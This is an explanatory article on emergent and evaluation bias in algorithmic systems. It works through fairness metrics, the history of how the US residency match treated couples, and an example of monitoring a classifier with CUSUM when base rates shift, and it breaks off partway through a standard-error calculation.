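# Emergent bias and evaluation bias: how fair systems become unfair after release, and how the make-up of a benchmark hides it

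## What the two biases are and how they are measured

Emergent bias is unfairness that appears in a computer system after its release because its users, the society around it or accepted knowledge has changed. Evaluation bias is a misleading test result that arises when the people, conditions or labels in the test differ from those in actual use. Both can affect a hospital's risk calculator, a property tax model or a chatbot. Developers mostly learn about unfairness through tests, so evaluation bias can keep them from noticing emergent bias.

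### Emergent bias

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum set out the usual definition of bias: a system is biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair if it denies somebody a good, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. In *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Friedman, Brok and colleagues add that discrimination must be both systematic and unfair to count as bias. A thermometer that reads half a degree high for everybody errs systematically, but it leaves nobody worse off than others. A typing error that causes one applicant to be refused a loan is unfair, but it does not recur.

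Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that are usually older than the system. For example, designers may unknowingly write software that suits men better than women. Technical bias comes from how designers solve technical problems. One mechanical voting machine, for instance, placed the ballot text well above eye level for short voters, many of them elderly women. Emergent bias arises only when real users take up the system, typically some time after the designers have finished.

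One of the two causes of emergent bias is new knowledge in society that the system does not or cannot incorporate. Suppose doctors discover that a disease shows itself differently in women, but an older diagnostic program still checks for the signs known from men. The program missed sick women before the discovery too, but its grounds for passing them over are no longer reasonable. Because the 1996 definition depends on whether the grounds are reasonable, a program can become biased in this sense while its code and outputs stay the same.

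The other cause is a mismatch, in expertise or values, between the users the designers assumed and the actual users. Word processors that imitate a typewriter disadvantage people in countries where nobody used typewriters. As an example of a mismatch in values, Friedman and colleagues cite American educational software built around competitive games, which can hold back pupils whose culture prizes cooperation. A mismatch can also develop slowly, as it did when more couples began to enter the US medical residency match.

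A reviewer can almost always find preexisting and technical bias in a design before release. Emergent bias may not be visible until after release, which is why Friedman and colleagues advised designers to write down who the system is for. Later users can then at least notice if it wasn't designed for them.

*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) broadens the category of emergent bias by treating it as a feedback effect, in which a system's decisions change the conditions it later assesses. If managers watch one factory more closely than another, they will record more mistakes there, and a model trained on those records will recommend watching it even more closely. According to *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020), critics have said that research on fair machine learning focuses too much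 on preexisting bias and neglects technical and emergent bias.

### Evaluation bias among the sources of harm

The term evaluation bias belongs to a different scheme, which follows the production of a machine-learning model (a program that derives its rules from examples) from raw data to daily use. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, distinguish seven points at which harm can enter:

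- Historical bias: the data describe the world accurately, and the world is unjust.
- Representation bias: the sample behind the model contains too little of some part of the population.
- Measurement bias: a recorded quantity stands in badly for the real one, as arrests do for crimes.
- Aggregation bias: one model serves groups that need different ones.
- Learning bias: the training method widens differences in performance.
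- Evaluation bias: the benchmark, meaning the fixed set of test items on which developers compare systems, does not represent the population of use.
- Deployment bias: people use the model for a problem other than the one it was built to solve.

Representation bias and evaluation bias both involve an unbalanced dataset, but the first can cause a model's errors and the second can hide them. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher who trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women to the training data and the model improves. Her problem was representation bias, which she could fix because she found it in testing. If her test data had included hardly any women, the same faulty model would have scored well because of evaluation bias.

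Evaluation bias also has a wider effect than bias in a training set, because a poor benchmark misdirects everyone who competes on it, not only those who train on a particular dataset. Suresh and Guttag's example is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial face analysis that found high error rates for darker-skinned women, whom the common benchmarks barely included.

Deployment bias occurs when people use a system for a purpose other than the one it was designed for. An example is a court using a tool that predicts reoffending to help set the length of a sentence, even if the tool predicts well and the defendants resemble those in the test.

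Emergent bias is not a separate category among Suresh and Guttag's seven. They put part of it under representation bias, noting that data representative of Boston 30 years ago will probably not reflect the city today. This overlap is harmless as long as readers remember that the 1996 scheme classifies an unfairness by its origin and the later one by the stage of the work at which it entered. Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, list both biases among 23 types and warn that the types are intertwined.

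### The measures

Most fairness measures apply to systems that make a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient will fall ill. Such a system usually gives each person a score and flags those who score above a threshold. The table gives invented results for one such system and two groups of 1,000 people each. In each group, 200 people truly have the outcome, so the base rate is 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
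|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 160 | 120 |
| Real cases missed | 40 | 80 |
| Non-cases flagged | 60 | 20 |
| Non-cases not flagged | 740 | 780 |
| Accuracy (share of correct predictions) | 90% | 90% |
| True positive rate (share of real cases flagged) | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate (share of non-cases flagged) | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Positive predictive value (share of flagged people who are real cases) | 73% | 86% |
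| Share of the group flagged | 22% | 14% |

Accuracy is the same for both groups, but a sick person in group B is twice as likely to be missed as one in group A, and a healthy person in group A is three times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026) makes the same point about police face recognition, where the two kinds of mistake harm very different people.

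A group gap is the difference in a measure between two groups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, subtract the advantaged group's value from the disadvantaged group's, with zero meaning parity. If group B is disadvantaged, the gap in true positive rate is −20 percentage points and the gap in positive predictive value is +13. Fairness drift is a change in this gap after release. If both true positive rates fell by ten points, the system would get worse without fairness drift. If only group B's rate fell by that much, the gap would widen to −30.

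Demographic parity, one of three fairness conditions that recur in the literature, requires the system to flag both groups at equal rates. The system here fails this condition because it flags 22% of one group and 14% of the other. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to demographic parity. A lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass, provided it selected the same percentage of each. More seriously, a flawless predictor would fail if the groups had different base rates, since with base rates of 10% and 30% it would flag 10% and 30%. The paper instead proposes equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, and which a flawless predictor always satisfies.

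The third condition, calibration, requires scores to match how often the outcome occurs. Among people who receive a score of 0.3, three in ten should have the outcome, and for fairness this should hold within each group. Even a calibrated score cannot be used to tell with certainty whether a particular person will have the outcome.

These conditions conflict when base rates differ between groups. A model that fits each group as well as possible will then be calibrated in each, but it will generally violate equalized odds and demographic parity. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, conclude that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness even when the data represent the population properly. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan,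 partly defends comparing error rates, because the comparison shows who is harmed by mistakes and publishing it gives decision makers a reason to collect better data. Both points seem right, so a gap between groups is a reason to investigate its cause.

### Why the make-up of a test set matters

The error that a test reports for everyone together is a weighted average:

overall error = (share of A × error in A) + (share of B × error in B)

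A model's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on each group, weighted by the group's share of the test set. For example, a model might err on 2% of group A and 20% of group B. If the test set is 90% A and 10% B, the overall error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If the groups are equal in size, the same model's overall error is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

Both figures are correct. If nine in ten users belong to group A, 3.8% is the right forecast of the average error across all users. It is misleading if the groups are present in different proportions, or if someone takes it as the error rate for group B.

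The weights also determine which model ranks higher. Suppose a second model errs on 4% of group A and 8% of group B. Its overall error rate on the 90/10 test is 4.4%, worse than the first model's 3.8%. On the balanced test its error rate is 6%, better than the first model's 11%. The second model has the lower error rate whenever group B makes up more than one seventh of the test items.

Benchmarks also steer development. On the 90/10 test, cutting the error in group A by one point improves the overall score as much as cutting the error in group B by nine points. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) compares an unrepresentative benchmark to an instrument calibrated to the wrong population, and argues that it rewards biased outputs. The arithmetic supports this, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

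The obvious remedy is to report results for each group separately, and *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends reporting the worst group's performance beside the average. However, a group's result is unreliable when the test set includes few of its members. If a test set of 1,000 contains ten members of group B, a model with a true error rate of 20% in that group has about a one in nine chance of making no mistakes on them. With 100 members, the margin of error is still about eight percentage points either way. Davis and colleagues found this problem in data on surgical patients at US veterans' hospitals, where the test data included so few women that many estimates for them were very imprecise.

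Headcounts are not enough either, because the way people enter the data can distort the result. Suppose that 1,000 people in group B share the same symptoms and 100 of them have a disease, but half of those 100 never reach a clinic and are missing from the data. The data then contain 950 people and 50 cases, a rate of 5.3%. A model that predicts 5.3% for such people will look calibrated, although the true rate is 10%. Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect this error from the observed data without knowing how the selection worked.

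### Where the two biases meet

A test set samples particular people at a particular time. Suppose group B made up a tenth of users when its makers assembled the test set, and has since grown to half. The error rate is still 20% for group B and 2% for the other group. The overall error rate among current users is now 11%, but the old test set still gives 3.8%. This is a distribution shift, meaning any difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. It is the easy case, because anyone who knows the two groups' error rates and their new shares can recalculate the overall rate.

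Reweighting a test set does not help when the error rate within a group has changed. For example, a model might have a 2% error rate in both groups at release, but its error rate in group B might later rise to 20% because people in that group now write, or fall ill, in ways that were absent from its training data. The old test items from group B still reflect the old behaviour, so even a balanced test set from that time would show a 2% error rate for each group. Correcting the estimate would require new data.

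Weighting cannot correct for a group that the test left out, because there is no measured error for that group to multiply by its share of the population. The same limit applies in medicine when researchers extend a trial's result to a wider population. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) notes that weighting gives an unbiased answer only if the researchers have measured everything that alters the effect and every kind of unit could have entered the sample.

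Some shifts are easy to notice. Davis and colleagues report that early in the coronavirus pandemic, changes in patients and their symptoms increased one sepsis model's alerts by 43%, and its operators temporarily switched it off. Harm confined to a small group doesn't produce such an obvious signal, so someone has to compare predictions with outcomes for each group after release. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes two common obstacles: the true outcomes may be missing, and data protection law may prevent an operator from collecting race or other sensitive attributes.

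## Two early cases: the medical residency match and the British Nationality Act program

Friedman and Nissenbaum applied their three categories to particular systems, two of which illustrate emergent bias. One is the National Resident Matching Program, which has assigned new American doctors to their first hospital jobs since 1952. The other is a 1980s research program that applied the British Nationality Act. The match is much better documented, because unhappy couples left it and economists later studied and rebuilt it.

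### How the match works

Before the match existed, hospitals competed for students by hiring them earlier and earlier. The economist Alvin Roth (1984) reports in *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents* that by 1944 hospitals were appointing students two years before the job began. Medical schools ended this by withholding transcripts and references until an agreed date. Hospitals then gave students less and less time to answer offers. In 1945 students had ten days, and by 1949 the American Hospital Association was rejecting twelve hours as too long. The medical associations therefore agreed on a central clearinghouse. Students and hospitals would still interview each other, but each would then submit a ranked list, which the clearinghouse would use to match them.

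Roth proved that the clearinghouse's method is equivalent to deferred acceptance, a procedure that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published ten years after the match had begun using it. With hospitals making the offers, it runs as follows:

1. Each hospital offers its posts to the students at the top of its list.
2. Each student holds on to the best offer so far and refuses the rest.
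3. A hospital that receives a refusal makes an offer to the next student on its list. A student who gets a better offer gives up the one she was holding, and that hospital moves down its list too.
4. When no hospital has an offer left to make, the offers that students are holding become final.

The outcome is a stable matching, which means that nobody has an unacceptable assignment and that no student and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got. If a hospital prefers a certain student to one it ended up with, it must already have made her an offer, because it works down its list in order. She can only have refused that offer for a job she liked better.

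Stability matters because the match is voluntary. A student and a hospital that prefer each other to their assignments can make a private arrangement. *The Origins, History, and Design of the Resident Match* (Roth, 2003) cites the example of Britain, where regions of the National Health Service set up their own clearinghouses after appointments there had also moved earlier. Several regions used unstable methods, which failed once applicants and hospitals learned to bypass them, while the clearinghouses that produced stable matchings survived.

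### Why the match failed couples

The method first proposed could punish a student for ranking an ambitious choice first. If she didn't get it, her second-choice hospital might already be full, even if it wanted her most. Student representatives objected, and the organisers replaced the method before the first real match. Deferred acceptance assumes that a student's opinion of a job does not depend on where somebody else works. That may not hold for couples, but few were there to object because nearly all medical students were men.

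That assumption weakened as women entered medicine. *Matching with Couples* (Kojima, Pathak and Roth, 2013) reports that women made up 8% of US medical graduates in 1967–68 and 21% ten years later. *Health Womanpower* (Helgerman, 2024) reports a similar rise in women's share of all medical students, from 9.6% in 1970 to 26.5% in 1980, and examines how federal pressure against sex discrimination in admissions and a large expansion in places contributed. With more women in medical school, more students were married to each other and looking for two jobs in one place.

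The organisers did notice. Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, dates their first attempts to accommodate couples to the 1960s, and the rule that caused the trouble was itself an attempt at a remedy, introduced in the early 1970s. It worked roughly like this:

1. Two students registered as a couple, defined "communities" of hospitals where they would both be willing to work, and named one of themselves the "leading member". Each still submitted an individual list.
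2. The algorithm matched the leading member.
3. It then cut the partner's list down to jobs in the same community and matched the partner from what was left.

Roth has used an example to show what could go wrong. A couple's first choice is a particular pair of good jobs in Boston, and their second choice is a particular pair of good jobs in New York. The leading member gets the good Boston job. The partner's list now contains only Boston jobs, and the partner ends up in a poor one because the preferred Boston hospital fills its posts with people it ranks higher. If both New York hospitals would have preferred this couple to the people they received, the matching is unstable, because the couple would also rather be in New York. The couple could not express this preference in advance, because neither list let them rank two decent jobs in New York above one excellent and one poor job in Boston.

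A couple could lose their second choice because the rule never checked it, whereas a single student who missed her first choice moved on to her second. This disadvantage was systematic and unrelated to how good the two doctors were, so it fits the 1996 definition of bias.

Increasing numbers of couples responded by leaving the match and negotiating with hospitals directly. More than 95% of eligible students and hospitals took part in the early years, but participation began to fall in the early 1970s, and Roth cites a 1973 article that partly attributed this to married couples. The old rule often placed both partners in the same city, as Roth notes, but the couples often turned those jobs down. Anyone who judged the rule by the share of couples it kept together would have thought it was working.

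### Joint lists and the new algorithm

In 1980 Anthony and Ellen Elias proposed that couples should rank pairs of jobs, and couples in the match could first do so in 1983. The couple in the example could now list the two Boston jobs first, the two New York jobs second, and the mixed Boston pair much further down. Such lists get long, since two people with ten hospitals each can form 100 pairs. In the similar match for American psychologists, Kojima and his co-authors found that couples listed 81 pairs on average, while single applicants listed fewer than eight programs.

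Joint lists removed the main unfairness, but a market with couples may have no stable matching. Roth gives a small example, due to Bettina Klaus and Flip Klijn, in which two hospitals, North and South, have one post each. Anna and Ben are a couple who will accept only one arrangement, Anna at North and Ben at South. Carl is single and prefers North to South. North prefers Anna to Carl, and South prefers Carl to Ben.

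Anna starts at North and Ben at South, while Carl has no job. South prefers Carl to Ben, so Carl takes Ben's place. Anna won't stay without Ben, so she leaves North. Carl prefers North, which is now empty, and moves there. That leaves South empty, and the couple can return, since North prefers Anna to Carl and South prefers Ben to nobody. Everyone is back where they started, and each possible arrangement leads to another.

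The same problem can disrupt deferred acceptance in a large market. North may have rejected someone to hold Anna's application. If Anna then withdraws because Ben has lost his post, North regrets that rejection. This never happens when all the applicants are single.

The match commissioned a new algorithm in 1995, adopted it in May 1997 and first used it in March 1998. Roth and Peranson, in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999), describe how it deals with such regrets. The algorithm begins with every post vacant and brings in applicants one at a time. Each applicant works down their list until a hospital has a vacancy or prefers them to someone it is holding. Anyone who loses a post this way starts applying again. If that person belongs to a couple, the algorithm also withdraws the partner, and the two move on to other pairs on their joint list. It then returns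 to the post the partner has left and lets applicants who would prefer it apply again. It continues until no such instability remains, and it checks for endless loops like the one with Anna, Ben and Carl.

Roth and Peranson tried several versions on the real lists from 1993, 1994 and 1995, and every version found a stable matching each time. They also tested whether the processing order favoured anyone. Bringing in couples after all the single applicants produced the fewest loops and did not change either group's prospects, so they chose that order. The check was sensible because a rule that processes one group last can disadvantage that group and still easily look harmless to a programmer.

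### Why failures are rare

*Couples can be tractable* (2023) proves that the general problem is hard. Even if each couple applies to a single pair of hospitals, no fast method can always get close to the smallest possible number of unstable pairs unless P = NP, which would mean that a huge class of apparently hard problems has fast solutions. The paper also identifies many more kinds of market in which a fast method exists, and suggests these help to explain the residency match's success.

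Kojima and colleagues offer another explanation based on market size. In a large market with few couples and short preference lists, a displaced applicant is likely to find a vacancy before the chain of displacements leads back to the couple who started it. They prove that the probability of a stable matching approaches 1 as the market grows, if the number of couples grows slowly enough. In their simulations with at least 2,000 posts, where the number of couples was the square root of the number of posts (about 45 couples for 2,000 posts), a stable matching existed at least 96% of the time. They also found a stable matching in each of the nine years of the psychologists' match that they examined.

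The residency match has many more couples than those simulations assumed. NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026) reports 1,258 couples and 44,344 posts, and the square root of 44,344 is about 211. The tests on real lists are therefore better evidence for this market than the simulations.

The couples' match rate in 2026 was 93.0%, close to the 93.5% for final-year students at US medical schools that grant the MD degree. Couples made up about 5% of the applicants who submitted lists. The similar rates suggest that applying as a couple no longer carries a large penalty, although a match rate does not show how far down their lists couples had to go. The rate was also 93% in 1987, when joint lists were already in use and 646 of 694 applicants in couples found posts.

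### Two complaints of a different kind

The redesign of the 1990s had more to do with an older complaint, that the match favoured hospitals over students, than with couples. In deferred acceptance, the side that makes the offers gets its best result among all stable matchings, and the other side gets its worst. Suppose that Dora prefers City hospital and Emil prefers Lake, while City prefers Emil and Lake prefers Dora. Two stable matchings are then possible. If the hospitals make the offers, City gets Emil and Lake gets Dora, so both students end up with their second choice. If the students apply to the hospitals instead, both get their first choice.

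The organisers knew this early on. According to The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Match, Part 3* (2020), an article on a medical education blog, the match's consultant Elliott Peranson acknowledged it in a 1975 letter, but the organisation refused to admit it publicly until the mid-1990s. Kevin Williams, one of the main critics, became interested in the subject as a medical student who wanted to match with his wife.

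Friedman and Nissenbaum classed the advantage for hospitals as preexisting bias. That seems right about its origin, since the method gave hospitals priority from the first match. But the complaint about it, like the couples' complaint, grew stronger because the population of applicants changed. In 1952 there were 10,414 posts for 5,681 students, and 84% of the students got their first choice even though hospitals made the offers. By 1976, with many foreign graduates taking part, there were 16,112 posts for 16,728 applicants, so the choice between one stable matching and another mattered more.

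The choice of algorithm still affected very few people. Roth and Peranson ran the old algorithm and the new one, in which applicants make the proposals, on the lists from five years. Between 14 and 21 applicants a year, about 0.1%, would have received a different result. Of the 91 people affected over the five years, 65 did better under the new algorithm and 26 did worse. Some did worse because the rule that the proposing side always gains does not hold when the match includes couples and linked posts. For those affected, however, the difference could be between living in Seattle and living in Miami, and this helped persuade the board to make the change.

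The other complaint came from people concerned about rural hospitals. A 1981 letter pointed out that about 100 hospitals filled every post while more than 100 received no applications, and warned that a method favouring students would make this worse. Friedman and Nissenbaum did not count this as bias, because rural hospitals lost out when few students wanted to work there, and students may reasonably prefer to train elsewhere.

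The warning was also mathematically wrong. Roth proved that when everyone ranks their options strictly and there are no couples, every stable matching fills the same posts. He later showed that a hospital with empty posts gets the same students in every stable matching. Changing who makes the offers could therefore neither help nor hurt rural hospitals. Couples make exceptions possible, but in the five years of tests the number of applicants matched never changed by more than one.

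### The British Nationality Act program

In 1986 Marek Sergot and colleagues published a program that expressed the British Nationality Act 1981 as a set of logical rules. Given facts about a person's birth, parents and residence, it could work out whether that person was a citizen. It was an experiment to test whether a logic-based programming language could handle legislation, so Friedman and Nissenbaum were describing risks in its possible use, not recorded harm. Any unfairness in the Act itself would pass into the program as preexisting bias, but the emergent biases had other sources.

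One was a mismatch in expertise. People who knew the law well designed the program, but a lay person, or an adviser without legal training, might use it. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, describes two features that make this mismatch serious. The program handles vague concepts such as "good character" by asking the user whether they apply. It also treats a statement as false if it cannot establish that the statement is true. Its designers considered this acceptable because legislation often spells out every case in which a condition holds.

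If an applicant has a minor conviction from many years ago, a lawyer answering the question about good character knows how officials and courts have treated such cases. A lay user has to guess, but the program's conclusion will look just as certain. A lawyer may also realise that a refusal was caused by a missing document about a parent, while a lay user may assume the refusal is legally correct. People who rely on inexpert help would do worse than people with expert help, for reasons unrelated to their right to citizenship.

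The other source of emergent bias was new legal knowledge. Courts keep deciding what the words of an Act mean, and the program could not take in those decisions by itself. The designers had kept its rules close to the wording of the Act, partly to make later changes easier to add, but somebody still had to add them. Until then, the program could reject people whom the courts would now accept. The two problems make each other worse, because a user who has to interpret a vague term also has to keep up with the case law on it, and a lay user is the least likely to have done so.

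### Three ways to limit emergent bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum recognised that no designer can prepare for every future use, and made three suggestions. The first is to anticipate the settings in which a system will probably be used and design for those. For the nationality program, this would have meant assuming from the start that people without legal training would use it, and explaining its questions accordingly.

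The second applies when designers cannot provide for a wider range of users. They should then state the system's limits clearly and prominently, for example on one of the first screens. A notice that the program requires a legal expert, and that it covers the law only up to a certain date, would have taken almost no effort to add. It would protect people less than a better design, since someone who cannot afford a lawyer may ignore the warning and use the program anyway.

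The third is that those who run a system should act when a bias emerges. Friedman and Nissenbaum cited the residency match as a good example, because its organisers changed the algorithm to treat couples more fairly. But the organisers were slow. Roughly two decades passed between the first signs of trouble in the 1960s and the joint lists of 1983, and their earlier remedy was the leading-member rule. They also had a warning that many operators lack, because unhappy couples could leave the match and find jobs on their own, which showed up in the participation figures. Applicants for citizenship have no such alternative, since they cannot arrange it privately with a willing official.

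## A worked example: one unchanged classifier when a disease becomes commoner in one group

A classifier can become less fair by some measures even if nobody alters it and it is used on the same groups. Suppose a hospital screens two groups of patients for a disease. In both groups, the classifier flags 80% of the people who have the disease and 10% of those who don't. At release, 10% of each group has the disease. A few years later, the share is still 10% in group A but has risen to 30% in group B.

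### How the base rate affects each measure

People with the disease make up a share of the group equal to the base rate, and the classifier flags them at the true positive rate (TPR). It flags everybody else at the false positive rate (FPR). Adding the two gives the flagging rate:

flagging rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

The first term is the flagged real cases, so dividing it by the flagging rate gives the positive predictive value:

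positive predictive value = base rate × TPR ÷ flagging rate

The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who are truly free of the disease:

negative predictive value = (1 − base rate) × (1 − FPR) ÷ (1 − flagging rate)

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 people in each group.

| | Group A, and group B at release | Group B later |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 30% |
| Real cases flagged | 80 | 240 |
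| Real cases missed | 20 | 60 |
| Healthy people flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Healthy people not flagged | 810 | 630 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Flagging rate | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Equalized odds still holds, because the true and false positive rates are the same in both groups. Demographic parity no longer holds, because the classifier flags a larger share of group B than of group A, with a gap of 14 percentage points. About three quarters of the flagged people in group B are now ill, compared with about half in group A. If doctors send home everyone the classifier doesn't flag, they now miss 60 sick people per 1,000 in group B and 20 in group A.

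*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the general rule that as a disease becomes more common, a positive result is more likely to be correct and a negative result is less likely to be. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* shows that overall accuracy falls as prevalence rises if a test correctly identifies a larger share of healthy people than of sick people. This classifier correctly identifies 90% of healthy people and 80% of sick people, so its overall accuracy in group B drops by two percentage points even though both of those rates stay the same.

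### Which fairness criteria can move

In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (February 2026), Asiaee and Aryan prove a general version of this result. They assume that the distribution of the features the classifier uses stays the same among people in the same group with the same outcome. In the example, the proportion of group B who are sick has changed, but the mix of symptoms and test results among the group's sick people has not, nor has the mix among its healthy people.

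If the features of sick people in a group have the same distribution as before, so do their scores. The same share of them therefore scores above the threshold, and the true positive rate cannot change. The same argument applies to healthy people and the false positive rate. Any criterion that depends only on these two rates, such as equalized odds, must hold after the shift if it held before. Demographic parity and equal predictive values also depend on the base rate, so they can fail.

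The paper proves a stronger result for demographic parity. A classifier that flags two groups at equal rates before and after base rates change must either be useless, flagging sick and healthy people at the same rate, or meet a narrow condition: the change in each group's base rate, multiplied by that group's TPR minus its FPR, must be the same in both groups. Here TPR minus FPR is 0.7 in each group, so a 20-point rise in group B's base rate adds 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to its flagging rate. Parity would have held only if group A's base rate had also risen by 20 points.

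Asiaee and Aryan checked the theorem on synthetic data, varying the two groups' base rates. The equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03 throughout, while the flagging gap rose from almost zero to more than 0.2. They built the data to satisfy their assumption, so the experiment confirms the algebra but cannot show how often real diseases meet the assumption.

Demographic parity is the more stable criterion when the groups' shares of the population change but nothing changes within either group. In this case, which Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) consider in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, the overall flagging rate stays constant if and only if the classifier flags both groups at the same rate. A hospital that expects its mix of patients to change therefore has reason to prefer a different criterion from one that expects a disease to spread unevenly.

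Patients can be worse off while equalized odds holds, so the theorem is not enough reason to prefer it, even though a criterion that cannot drift needs no upkeep. Suppose the classifier's scores were calibrated at release and it flags anyone who scores at least 0.3. Group B's base rate has since gone from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 3 to 7, which multiplies each patient's odds of being ill by about 3.9. A patient in group B with a score of 0.3 now has a 62% risk. A patient in group B whose true risk is 30% scores only 0.10, so the classifier does not flag her, although it would flag a patient in group A with the same risk. Equalized odds does not measure this difference in treatment.

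### When the assumption fails

Medical statistics often treats a test's true and false positive rates as fixed. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls them stable for practical purposes but notes that they can vary with prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) treats this variation as a practical problem. When a test developed where a disease is common is used where it is rarer, it typically detects a smaller share of the sick and correctly clears a larger share of the healthy. One reason is that the sick in a specialist clinic tend to be more severely ill, and so are easier to recognise.

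The symptoms of a disease can also change as it becomes more common. If a new variant with milder symptoms caused the rise in group B, the classifier might catch only 60% of the sick people there. The groups' true positive rates would then differ by 20 points, violating equalized odds, and the flagging rate in group B would be 0.25 instead of 0.31. In an extreme case, the true positive rate in group B could fall to one third. The classifier would then flag 17% of the group, the same as at release, so monitoring only the flagging rate would not reveal that it was missing 200 of 300 sick people.

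The example also starts from a special case, in which error rates are equal across groups. Pfohl and colleagues simulated several ways in which groups can differ and compared performance after adjusting for the outcome. Performance was generally equal only when the groups differed in base rates alone and the model did not use group membership. Many real classifiers will start with unequal error rates, and the theorem then guarantees only that the inequality stays the same.

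### A correction and its costs

For those who need demographic parity, for instance because a law requires it, Asiaee and Aryan propose a correction that needs no new diagnoses:

1. Estimate each group's new base rate from recent patients' features.
2. Adjust every score to the new base rate, as in the calculation that turned 0.3 into 0.62.
3. Choose a separate threshold for each group so that the classifier flags the same share of each.

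They tested it on synthetic data in which the two groups' base rates, 30% and 50%, swapped places. The correction cut the flagging gap from 0.106 to 0.020 and reduced accuracy from 82.7% to about 81%. But the equalized odds gap, here the sum of the differences in the two error rates, rose from 0.029 to about 0.15, and the gap in positive predictive value grew from 0.144 to about 0.23. Changing the thresholds without adjusting the scores cut the flagging gap to 0.023, so the score adjustment added little on that measure. On census income data resampled to create a moderate shift, the correction reduced the flagging gap from 0.189 to 0.013 and accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%.

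In the hospital, demographic parity would be a poor aim. If the classifier flagged only 17% of group B, as it does in group A, it could catch at most 170 of the 300 sick people there, or 57%, even if every flag were right. If it instead flagged 31% of group A to match group B, at least 210 of the flags would fall on healthy people, since only 100 people in group A are sick. Adjusting the scores and keeping one threshold makes more sense medically, because patients with equal risk then get equal treatment. But it would flag even more of group B, which would widen the flagging gap and break equalized odds.

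### Monitoring with a cumulative sum

A hospital that checks its gaps every month needs a rule for telling a lasting change from a bad month. One well-tested rule is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which a statistician named Page developed for industrial process control. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, a 2024 study led by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), apply it to medical AI. For a gap between groups, it works like this:

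new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + gap − allowance)

The allowance is the largest gap the hospital will ignore. Gaps above it raise the sum and gaps below it lower the sum, but never below zero, so a long run of small gaps cannot offset later large ones. The chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a set limit. The table shows the example with an allowance of 0.05 and a limit of 0.2, starting once group B's base rate has reached 30%.

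| Period | Flagging gap | Sum for flagging | True positive gap | Sum for true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.27 (alarm) | 0 | 0 |

The flagging gap triggers an alarm in the third period, but the true positive gap does not, however long monitoring continues. A chart of the gap in positive predictive value would trigger an alarm in the first period, because that gap is 0.30. Catching gaps in the other direction would require a second sum with the signs reversed.

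The rule takes longer to raise an alarm when the change is gradual. If group B's base rate rose by five points per period until it reached 30%, the flagging alarm would go off in the fifth period. If the rate stopped rising at 17%, the gap would stay just under the allowance and the alarm would never go off.

The flagging alarm is correct, but it doesn't show that the classifier has become worse at recognising the disease. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* advises hospitals to look for the cause of an alarm before deciding whether to correct anything. Here, staff could diagnose a random sample of both flagged and unflagged members of group B and find that the disease has become more common but the error rates haven't changed.

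Settings that reduce false alarms also slow detection. In the 2024 study, the researchers simulated a daily performance measure that fell from 0.86 to 0.83 and normally varied with a standard deviation of 0.05. With an allowance of 0.6 standard deviations and a limit of four, the chart took 26.5 days on average to detect the fall and gave a false alarm about every 404 days. Raising the limit to five lengthened the delay to 37 days and the time between false alarms to 1,251 days. Raising the allowance to one standard deviation as well almost eliminated false alarms, but detection took more than a year. An abstract published by SPIE, the optics society, describes an FDA tool that calculates suitable settings from the false alarm rate a hospital will accept.

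### The limit set by small groups

The table above used exact rates, whereas a hospital has to estimate them from the patients it sees. Suppose it sees 500 patients from each group per period. At a base rate of 10%, only 50 of each 500 are real cases, and only they count towards the true positive rate. The standard error of a true positive rate of 0.8 is then

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.06

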